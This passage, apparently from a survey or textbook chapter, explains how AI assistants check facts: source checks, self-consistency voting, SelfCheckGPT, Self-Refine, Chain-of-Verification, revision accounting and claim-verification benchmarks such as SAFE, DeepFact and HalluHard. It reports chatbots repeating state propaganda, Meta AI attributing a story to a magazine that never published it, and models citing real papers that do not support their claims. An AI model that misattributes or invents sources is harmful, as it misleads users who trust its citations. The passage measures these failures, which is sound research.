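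A smaller audit in July 2026 had better results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Half of the questions assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average and failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the story in most cases.

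NPR counted a reply as a debunking only if it challenged the false claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Google objected that some of the "failed" replies gave useful context and that few people ask such questions. But the strict standard is reasonable because many readers would miss a warning that comes late. Meta AI repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, attributed it to a magazine that had never published it, and gave its first warning in the sixth paragraph. Fifteen stories are too few to rank the chatbots precisely, and the audit's questions differ too much from NewsGuard's earlier ones to show a trend.

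In the audit, Claude cited more state-aligned sources in the replies where it failed than in those where it succeeded. NPR also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack that found more errors where reliable sources were scarce. New rumours are therefore harder to handle than old ones, because fact-checkers may not have written about them yet.

### Four checks, in order

An assistant can run four checks on a page before relying on it. The early checks need only the page itself, while the later ones need more searches. Checking each claim in the finished answer against its source is a separate step.

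1. **Does the page answer this question?** The passport office's page has to cover the right country, the right service and people applying from where the user lives. If it covers only first-time applicants, the assistant should search again, however official the page looks.
2. **Is it current?** The assistant should open the page and look for the date of the figure itself, since a snippet may omit it and a recently updated page can still contain old figures.
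3. **Is it independent?** Two travel sites that copied the same official notice count as one source. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and each site is right 80% of the time. If both sites independently give six weeks, the odds in its favour are $4\times4=16$ to 1, or about 94%. If one site copied the other, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.
4. **Does another source disagree?** The assistant should search without putting the expected answer in the query. "Passport renewal waiting time" can turn up a different figure, while "passport renewal six weeks" favours pages that agree.

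If two sources still disagree, their dates may explain why. If the dates don't explain it, the user needs to see both figures. Suppose the passport office gives a processing time of six weeks, and a news report from the same month describes delays of ten weeks. A user with a flight in eight weeks could miss the trip if the assistant mentioned only the official figure.

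## Checking an answer without outside evidence

Suppose the passport assistant has read its pages and drafts a reply: "Post the form on 3 March. Renewal takes six weeks, so your passport will arrive before your flight on 10 April." Six weeks from 3 March is 14 April, so the reply is wrong even if the waiting time is right. The assistant can find this mistake without another search by checking the draft against the question, the text already in its prompt and its parametric knowledge.

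In 2022 and 2023, researchers published four basic methods for checking a model's answer without outside evidence. The models they tested are obsolete and their scores are only of historical interest, but later methods build on the same procedures.

### Voting over several answers

Self-consistency means asking a model the same question many times and taking its most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used this method.

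1. The prompt includes a few worked examples, so that the model writes out its reasoning before each answer.
2. The model answers 40 times, with random choice among likely tokens switched on.
3. Software discards the reasoning and keeps the final answer, such as the number after "The answer is".
4. The software counts the answers and returns the most common one.

Voting among several solutions is based on the idea that different correct solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. It helped less on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, where accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.7%. Giving more weight to answers to which the model assigned a higher probability did not help, because its right and wrong solutions had similar probabilities.

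Suppose a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a passport will arrive in time, and each of five independent samples is right with probability 0.6. The chance that at least three are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2+\binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4+0.6^5\approx 0.346+0.259+0.078=0.683,$$

or 68%. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time. With 41 samples, the two figures are about 90% and 10%. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. If the model favours neither, voting does nothing. Wang and colleagues had a small model, UL2-20B, work out whether a coin was still heads up after four possible flips. It was right 50.4% of the time without voting and 50.5% with it.

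Voting can still help a model that is usually wrong, if its wrong answers differ from one another. If five samples are each right with probability 0.4 and no two wrong answers match, the right answer wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 66% of the time. Voting raised LaMDA-137B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 27.7%.

The calculation assumes independent samples, but they all come from the same weights. If the five samples always agree, the majority is right as often as a single sample, and voting only adds computation. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that more samples can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged.

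Voting can also make a model less accurate on some questions even when its average accuracy is good. Suppose a model's samples are right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. Taking the majority of five samples raises accuracy to 99% on the first half but lowers it to 16% on the second, so the average falls to 58%.

### Comparing samples sentence by sentence

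Voting works only when software can match the answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. A paragraph contains many claims, and two drafts are rarely identical, so SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence separately. Like semantic entropy, it uses agreement between samples, and it needs only the model's text.

1. The model writes its main answer, then 20 more with random sampling switched on.
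2. For each sentence in the main answer, the software shows a language model one of the other 20 and asks whether it supports the sentence.
3. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1. The average over the 20 is the sentence's score, and a high score suggests a hallucination.

If a draft contains the sentence "You can collect the passport in person" and 14 of the 20 other drafts support it, the score is the fraction that don't, which is 6/20, or 0.3.

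The researchers also tried four other comparisons. The simplest finds the word in each sentence that appears least often across the samples. Another uses an entailment model to estimate whether a sample contradicts the sentence. This method worked nearly as well as asking a language model and needed less computation.

The test used 238 passages about people that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia. Human annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely invented. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a score picks out one kind of sentence. A perfect method gets 100, and random scoring gets a result equal to the percentage of sentences of that kind. The middle column leaves out passages that were invented from start to finish.

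| Method | All inaccurate sentences | Invented sentences in mixed passages | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| Same question, using real Wikipedia text | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

Comparing samples found inaccurate sentences almost as well as checking against a reference text, but this is partly because nearly three-quarters of the sentences were inaccurate. It was much worse at finding invented statements in otherwise reasonable passages, which is closer to what a user needs today.

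The method takes a lot of computation. Each passage needed 20 extra drafts and, at an average of eight sentences, about 160 comparisons. With 4 drafts instead of 20, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The method may also flag a true but minor fact as an invention, because a draft that leaves the fact out doesn't support it.

### Critique and revision

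SelfCheckGPT flags doubtful sentences but doesn't rewrite them. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model as writer, critic and editor.

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A second prompt shows it the task and the draft, and asks for feedback that identifies a specific problem and proposes a change.
3. A third prompt adds the feedback, and the model writes a new draft. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt, so that the model is less likely to repeat a mistake.
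4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until the feedback calls for no more changes, or for at most four rounds.

In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which the next draft uses.

GPT-4's gains depended heavily on the task. Its score for writing a sentence that included 20 to 30 given words rose from 15% to 45%, and the share of programs it managed to speed up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its revised replies in conversations were preferred to the originals in 74.6% of comparisons, although a more engaging reply isn't necessarily more accurate. Its accuracy in maths barely changed, rising from 92.9% to 93.1%.

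The critic failed in maths because it rarely found anything wrong. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5%. The models could fix some of their mistakes but couldn't identify which answers were wrong. In the word task, by contrast, the critic could compare the sentence with a list of required words.

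### Chain-of-Verification

A model that can see a draft while checking it may repeat the draft's errors. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by hiding the draft from the model while it checked the draft's facts.

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the claims in it.
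3. It answers each question in a new prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other questions.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a revised version.

When asked to list politicians born in New York, a model might include Hillary Clinton. To check this, the model then answers a separate question about where she was born. It answers Chicago and removes her from the list.

The main tests used Llama 65B, without search. When the model listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of questions correctly when asked about each name separately. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, because in the researchers' examples the model tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained.

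Most of the improvement in the lists came from deleting names. The best version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Biographies show a similar pattern. The table uses FActScore, the share of facts that an automatic checker judges to be supported, using reference text. The last two columns are estimated from the other two.

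| Llama 65B biographies | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions answered alongside the draft | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Separate answers plus an explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The last version removed about half of the unsupported facts but few of the supported ones. Hiding the draft helped, and so did asking the model directly whether each answer contradicted the draft.

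### When revision helps and when it hurts

Every revision risks replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $b$ the share of those that revision makes wrong, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it makes right. Accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)c-ab,$$

so revision helps only if $(1-a)c$ exceeds $ab$. The table shows what happens to 100 questions when $b=0.05$ and $c=0.2$.

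| First answers right | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| 80 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 2 | −2.5 |

If a model's initial accuracy is $a$, and revision fixes a fraction $c$ of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction $b$ of its right ones, then revision raises accuracy only when $a$ is below $c/(b+c)$. When $c$ is four times $b$, for example, revision gains nothing at 80% accuracy and lowers accuracy at 90%, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

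Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. This challenged earlier reports of success, some of which had used the correct answers to decide what to revise, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* A system that revises only answers it has been told are wrong never turns a right answer into a wrong one ($b=0$), so revising can't lower its accuracy, but a deployed assistant isn't told which of its answers are wrong.

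### Tests on newer models

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues tested revision separately on each task, without tools or outside feedback. They used Mistral Large 2512, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model. Some tests used Gemini 3 Pro Preview and the others used Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google withdrew the preview. The tasks were logic formulas, two parts of the reasoning benchmark BBEH, multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games. For the BBEH and exam questions, the models wrote a separate critique before revising.

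Scores rose in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and test, and 19 of those gains were statistically significant. The largest and most consistent gains came on SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula.

| SAT problems solved | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
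| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% |

A SAT solution is easier to check than to find. In the formula "($x$ or not $y$) and ($y$ or $z$)", suppose $x$ is false, $y$ is true and $z$ is false. The second clause holds because $y$ is true. The first fails because both $x$ and "not $y$" are false. Changing $x$ to true makes the first clause hold too.

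These gains probably overstate the value of a second pass. The revision prompt included an instruction to check every clause in turn, while the first prompt only included one to find a solution. The second pass also gave the models more tokens to reason with, and the study did not compare revision with voting. Still, the models changed very few right answers to wrong ones on these problems, as expected when the check is reliable.

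Revision raised accuracy on some of the 23 kinds of task in BBEH and lowered it on others. Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, which require matching people to attributes from a list of clues, and by 12.7 points on calculations with time. It fell by 2.5 points on sports questions and by 4.3 on film recommendations. Gains tended to be larger on the kinds of task whose answers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated as easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65.

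Accuracy can also rise when a model changes most of its right answers to wrong ones. On 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 started with only 22 right answers, so its score could not fall far. It changed 17 of those to wrong answers but also corrected 22 wrong ones, and its score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) reported worse results for 29 open-weight models. The models were tested on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), GSM8K, and whether correlations justify a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The table applies the accounting above to both studies' results.

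| Model and test | Right at first ($a$) | Right made wrong ($b$) | Wrong made right ($c$) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19% | 35% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5% | 35% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27% | −0.3 |

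The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it lost accuracy because it started with so many more right answers.

Llama-3.1-8B's starting accuracy looks too low, since Command R7B, a model of similar size, scored 88.0% on GSM8K in a 2025 study. Some of Zhang's prompts asked directly for the final answer, so much of the 25.5-point gain may come from a second chance to reason rather than from checking. The Phi result is also flawed because about half of the model's first chains of reasoning hit a length limit.

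Zhang also tested a small classifier, called a gate, that uses signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer to decide whether to request a revision. This avoids unneeded revisions, unlike a rule that generates both answers and then picks one. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%.

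For each model and task, a developer could choose to never revise, always revise or use the gate. Zhang's recorded choices still did worse than the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. These results are exploratory, because the surviving records don't always show that the questions used to tune a gate were separate from those used to test it.

The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. On BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to revise the same first answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check did the least harm, while stronger encouragement to switch spoiled more answers than it fixed. An assistant that asks itself "Are you sure?" may therefore prompt itself to change a correct answer.

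The 2026 results support the warning from Huang and colleagues that revision without outside feedback can make answers worse, but not the broader claim that models can't correct themselves.

### Checking while reasoning

Strong models may gain less from a separate revision because they already correct themselves as they write. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested this kind of self-correction in seven open-weight models. They stopped a model 100 tokens into solving a maths problem and used another model to plant an error in the text. The first model then continued from the altered text as if it were its own.

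| GSM8K accuracy | Without a planted error | With a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |

R1 and QwQ, the two models trained to write long chains of reasoning, recovered most often, but Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 also recovered often without that training. The planted errors may have been easier to find than natural ones. For example, one question set overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, and the altered solution used 1.5, an error Llama 3.3 could correct by rereading the question.

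Correcting an error takes more than a signal that something is wrong. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correct answers to questions they had got wrong. Each model had to write itself a hint without revealing the answer, then try again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points, even though the models retried only wrong answers, so retrying could not lower accuracy. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains, and many contained repetition or invented text.

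The researchers treat this as an upper limit on self-correction in such models, reasoning that a model that fails when given the answer would also fail without it. That goes a little too far, because writing a useful hint that hides the answer is a different skill from fixing one's own mistake, and a model could be better at fixing its mistakes.

### Training models to judge their own answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues directly trained three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3B and 7B, to judge answers, using maths problems with known answers.

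1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem.
2. Software compares their answers with the correct one and labels each solution right or wrong.
3. The software drops badly formatted solutions and problems with no right solution, then selects equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from a variety of problems.
4. The model judges each selected solution and receives a reward when its judgement matches the label.

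For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the same models in the usual way, rewarding them for solving the problems. Each kind of training ran for 1,000 steps. The accuracy and length figures below are averages over six maths tests. In the judging test, the models assessed solutions written by a different model.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, trained to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
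| Problems solved, trained to judge | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Tokens per solution, trained to solve | 1,604 | 3,273 | 4,458 |
| Tokens per solution, trained to judge | 1,227 | 1,936 | 1,152 |
| Correct judgements, before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Correct judgements, trained to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Correct judgements, trained to judge | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and their own solutions were shorter. The researchers suggest that better judgement lets a model check its work when it needs to and skip pointless checks. They conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve a model's ability to judge solutions. Results from the two smaller models support this, but the 7B model judged almost as well after training to solve (68.8%) as after training to judge (69.5%).

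Alternating the two kinds of training gave better results for the 7B model, which then solved 40.3% of the problems. The trained model's verdicts could also improve voting. When the 1.5B model combined a majority vote with its verdicts on its own solutions, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 55.2% to 56.4%. Without training, adding the same model's verdicts to the vote lowered accuracy on the Minerva test from 14.3% to 10.7%.

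This training depends on known answers, even though the finished model checks its work without outside evidence. The method suits maths, where software can mark thousands of solutions. It's unclear from the study whether the benefit extends to larger models or other subjects.

### When checking is easier than answering

A self-check is most useful when confirming an answer takes less skill or knowledge than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that $83\times97=8{,}051$ takes one multiplication. Similarly, the assistant may need several attempts to find travel dates that suit the passport office, the airline and the user, but it can check a proposed plan by going through the dates one by one.

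Code falls partly into this group. A model can trace a short program without running it and find that a loop stops one step early. Running the program gives it outside evidence, which is usually better than its own reading of the code. Checking an answer against the user's instructions, such as "no more than 200 words" or "include the fee", can also work well because the instructions are in the prompt.

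Nothing in the sentence "Renewal takes six weeks" shows whether six is right, so to check it the model has to recall the waiting time again, as it did to write the sentence. When facts are related, the model can also check whether they are consistent. If a draft says that an office opened in 1990 and issued its first passport in 1985, at least one date must be wrong. But the contradiction doesn't show which one, and a draft with two wrong dates in the right order would pass.

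### Whether self-checking adds information

One objection to self-checking is that it can't add information, because the same model writes the draft and checks it. Information theory gives a precise version of this argument. Let $F$ be the fact the user wants, $W$ the model's weights and prompt, and $A$ any answer the model computes from $W$, with random sampling allowed. The mutual information $I(F;A)$ measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the fact. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that

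$$I(F;A)\le I(F;W).$$

Voting, critique and rereading cannot give an answer more information about a fact than the model's weights and prompt already contain. If the weights and prompt contain none, the model can only guess.

A model's answers can't contain more information than its weights, but its first answer may contain much less, so a second answer can add information without breaking that limit. When Llama 65B listed the wrong people, its weights still held many of the right birthplaces, and it gave them when asked a differently worded question. Chain-of-Verification also did more than delete mistakes. On questions that each had several answers, it raised the share of the correct answers that the model found from 38% to 46%.

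Self-checking is still limited when facts are missing from the model's weights. In the biography test, Dhuliawala and colleagues compared Chain-of-Verification with PerplexityAI, which used retrieval. Llama 65B with self-checking did better on more common facts, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises the same concern about engineering, where answers often depend on detailed and recently updated information. Without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer to an engineering question.

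The passport office's waiting time is a fact of this kind. If the model learned an old figure of three weeks, its draft will probably give that figure. The model will probably give the same figure when asked in a new prompt how long a renewal takes, so the comparison will find no conflict.

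## Checking an answer against sources

A search can catch the old three-week figure that a self-check misses. In claim verification, the assistant treats each statement in a finished draft as unproved and looks for pages that support or contradict it.

### Four claims and their verdicts

Most versions of the procedure have five steps.

1. **Split.** A model breaks the draft into single claims, each of which can be true or false by itself.
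2. **Complete.** The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with a name.
3. **Search.** Software runs one or more searches for each claim and collects passages.
4. **Label.** A model compares the claim with the passages and labels it supported, contradicted or unresolved.
5. **Revise.** The model keeps, corrects, qualifies or removes the claim.

Suppose the passport assistant has drafted this reply: "The passport office processes most online renewals within six weeks. It also has a fast service, which takes two weeks and costs 120 dollars. The strike planned for March won't delay renewals."

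| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Evidence found | Label | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passport office renews most online applications within six weeks | The office's page gives six weeks for nine in ten online applications | Supported | Keep |
| The passport office's fast renewal service takes two weeks | The same page gives two weeks | Supported | Keep |
| The passport office's fast renewal service costs 120 dollars | This year's fee list gives 150 dollars | Contradicted | Change to 150 dollars |
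| The strike planned for March won't delay passport renewals | A union notice confirms the strike, but no page gives its effect on renewals | Unresolved | "Staff plan to strike in March, and the office hasn't said whether this will delay renewals" |

More searching won't settle the last claim because the strike hasn't happened yet. A missing page isn't evidence that a claim is false, either. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its checker not to treat a failed page fetch as a contradiction. If a source supports only part of a claim, the checker must label the support partial.

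Splitting can change a claim's meaning before the search begins. A poor splitter might turn the first sentence into "The passport office renews applications within six weeks", which drops "most" and "online". If the office takes ten weeks to process postal applications, the checker may mark a correct sentence as contradicted. Dropping a word can also let a false claim through, as it would if the draft had said "everyone" gets a renewal within six weeks and the splitter left out "everyone".

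To avoid this, *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the checker the original sentence. Software maps which people, places, dates and other items in the sentence are linked by a checkable fact. If the map is compact, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. If the map is spread out or has separate pieces, the checker judges each link, still using the full sentence, and searches again only for the links it couldn't settle. The paper reports a better average score than earlier methods across five underlying models.

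Splitters also miss claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, had two people check the claims that Grok 4.1 Fast extracted from 100 of the AI summaries Google shows above its search results. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 other facts, so about one fact in six never reached the checker.

Revising an answer can involve qualifying or adding claims as well as removing them. For *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 AI-written reports on possible venture capital investments. The sources fully supported 84.2% of the claims and at least partly supported 93.3%. Of the 29 corrections, 12 qualified an overstatement, 8 removed or replaced an unsupported claim, 6 added something important that the report had left out, and 3 repaired a citation. A checker that looks only at the claims in the draft can't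 find such omissions.

### From RARR to SAFE

Researchers developed the parts of this procedure between 2022 and 2024. RARR, which Gao and colleagues published in 2022, starts from a finished text and writes questions that the text answers. It searches the web for each question and checks whether the evidence gives the same answer as the text. If it doesn't, a model edits the text, changing as little as possible. RARR then returns the revised text with a list of evidence.

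FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) scores text without revising it. It splits a biography into short "atomic" facts, compares each with Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Wang and colleagues credit it as the first method to check long texts this way. Checking each fact is more informative than giving the whole biography one verdict, which would usually be "partly wrong".

In *CRITIC*, also from 2023, Gou and colleagues had a model check its own draft with outside tools, using a search engine for factual questions and a program interpreter for calculations. The model wrote a critique based on the tool's output, revised the draft and could then repeat the process. This is close to *Self-Refine*, except that the tools supply new evidence for the critique.

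SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaced FActScore's fixed reference text with Google searches. For each claim, a model writes a search query, reads the snippets, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE's main weakness is that it reads only snippets. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFE can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is vaguely worded.

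### Checkers for long research reports

Long reports are harder to check because the evidence for one sentence may be scattered through a technical paper. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker for such reports called DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report to understand the claim, writes several different search queries and summarises the pages it finds. It then uses follow-up questions about each page to recover details that the summary left out. If there is still too little evidence and the budget allows, it searches again.

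The researchers compared checkers that all used GPT-4.1 on 621 claims from 15 reports. The third column below is estimated from the published precision and recall.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Overall accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41% | About a fifth | 55.9% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 99% | About three-quarters | 69.1% | $0.18 |
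| DeepFact-Eval | 88% | About a quarter | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 89% | About two-fifths | 76.3% | $0.21 |

SAFE rejected most of the good claims, often because it found no matching snippet, while GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every claim. DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1.

The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because the researchers used it to improve the benchmark. Experts labelled the claims, then reconsidered their labels whenever an agent disagreed and offered evidence. Two of the three agents were versions of DeepFact-Eval. DeepFact-Eval also agreed with the existing labels 82–85% of the time on two older collections that it hadn't helped create, which suggests that most of its advantage is real.

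Even this accuracy is too low for automatic deletion, though a warning from such a checker is a good reason to read the source. In a report with 90 sound claims and 10 bad ones, DeepFact-Eval would reject about 11 of the sound claims and catch 7 or 8 of the bad ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. At the listed price, checking the report would cost 116 dollars.

Reports also contain many claims without a citation beside them. *DEER* (2025) traces each such claim back to citations earlier in the report and tests whether one of those sources supports it. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) uses web searches to check a report's verifiable statements, whether or not they have a citation, and labels each one right, wrong or unknown. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), ReportBench compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited ones on the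 web.

Some developers train models on records of such checks. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the records come from a team of agents that extract the claims, plan the checks, carry them out, change the plan as evidence comes in and write up the verdicts.

### How much search helps a model find errors

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested whether models can find errors planted in otherwise accurate text. They took Wikipedia passages and question-and-answer data in English and Chinese, and had other models swap names, alter numbers or add invented details. A model scored 1 point for a correct verdict on a text, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "uncertain", so a model that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%.

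Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of 14 models, at 84.9% in English and 84.4% in Chinese. GPT-5.4 scored 71.3% and 63.1%, and Qwen3-8B scored 53.8% and 52.8%, barely better than if it had always been unsure. The models had more trouble finding the exact words that were wrong, which they need to do to revise an answer reliably. On this task in English, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 43.

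The researchers then gave web search results to five Qwen3 models, ranging from 8 to 235 billion parameters. On average, the models got better at detecting, locating and correcting the errors, and were less often uncertain. Search generally helped more than switching on the models' reasoning mode. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, but could still do worse than the best models did without search, partly because they made poor use of incomplete or irrelevant results.

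All five models come from one family, and without search they scored only 53–63% in Chinese. The test doesn't show how much Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 would gain. A strong model may gain less because it makes fewer errors, but search could still help a lot with facts newer than its training data.

### HalluHard: real references that lack the claim

Search helps a model check an answer, but a model that writes from search results can also misreport the pages it finds. HalluHard measures the errors that remain when models write long answers with citations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model, playing the user, asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims.

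For the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions and checked up to five claims per answer. Their judge, GPT-5-mini with search, can open full pages and PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is wrong or doesn't support it, so a true claim with a bad citation also counts. For programming, the judge marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist.

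| Hallucination rate, without → with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming (share of answers) | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

The questions are deliberately obscure, so these rates are much higher than a user would see with ordinary questions. Both models date from late 2025.

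For research papers, the published figures can be used to separate invented or misidentified references from real references that don't support the claim. The last column below is the total rate minus the rate of invented or misidentified references.

| Research papers | Bad reference | Real reference, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
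| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references for both models. It halved the second kind of error for Claude but hardly changed it for GPT, probably in part because the models retrieved different sources. GPT found more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedic pages. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract can cite it correctly and still make up the details.

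In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists and the citation was correct, but the questions were chosen to have answers that should not change. A reader who only confirmed that the paper exists would miss the error.

The judge also makes mistakes. On more than 120 claims about research papers, its verdict on a claim's content matched two human annotators' shared verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the claims.

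### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

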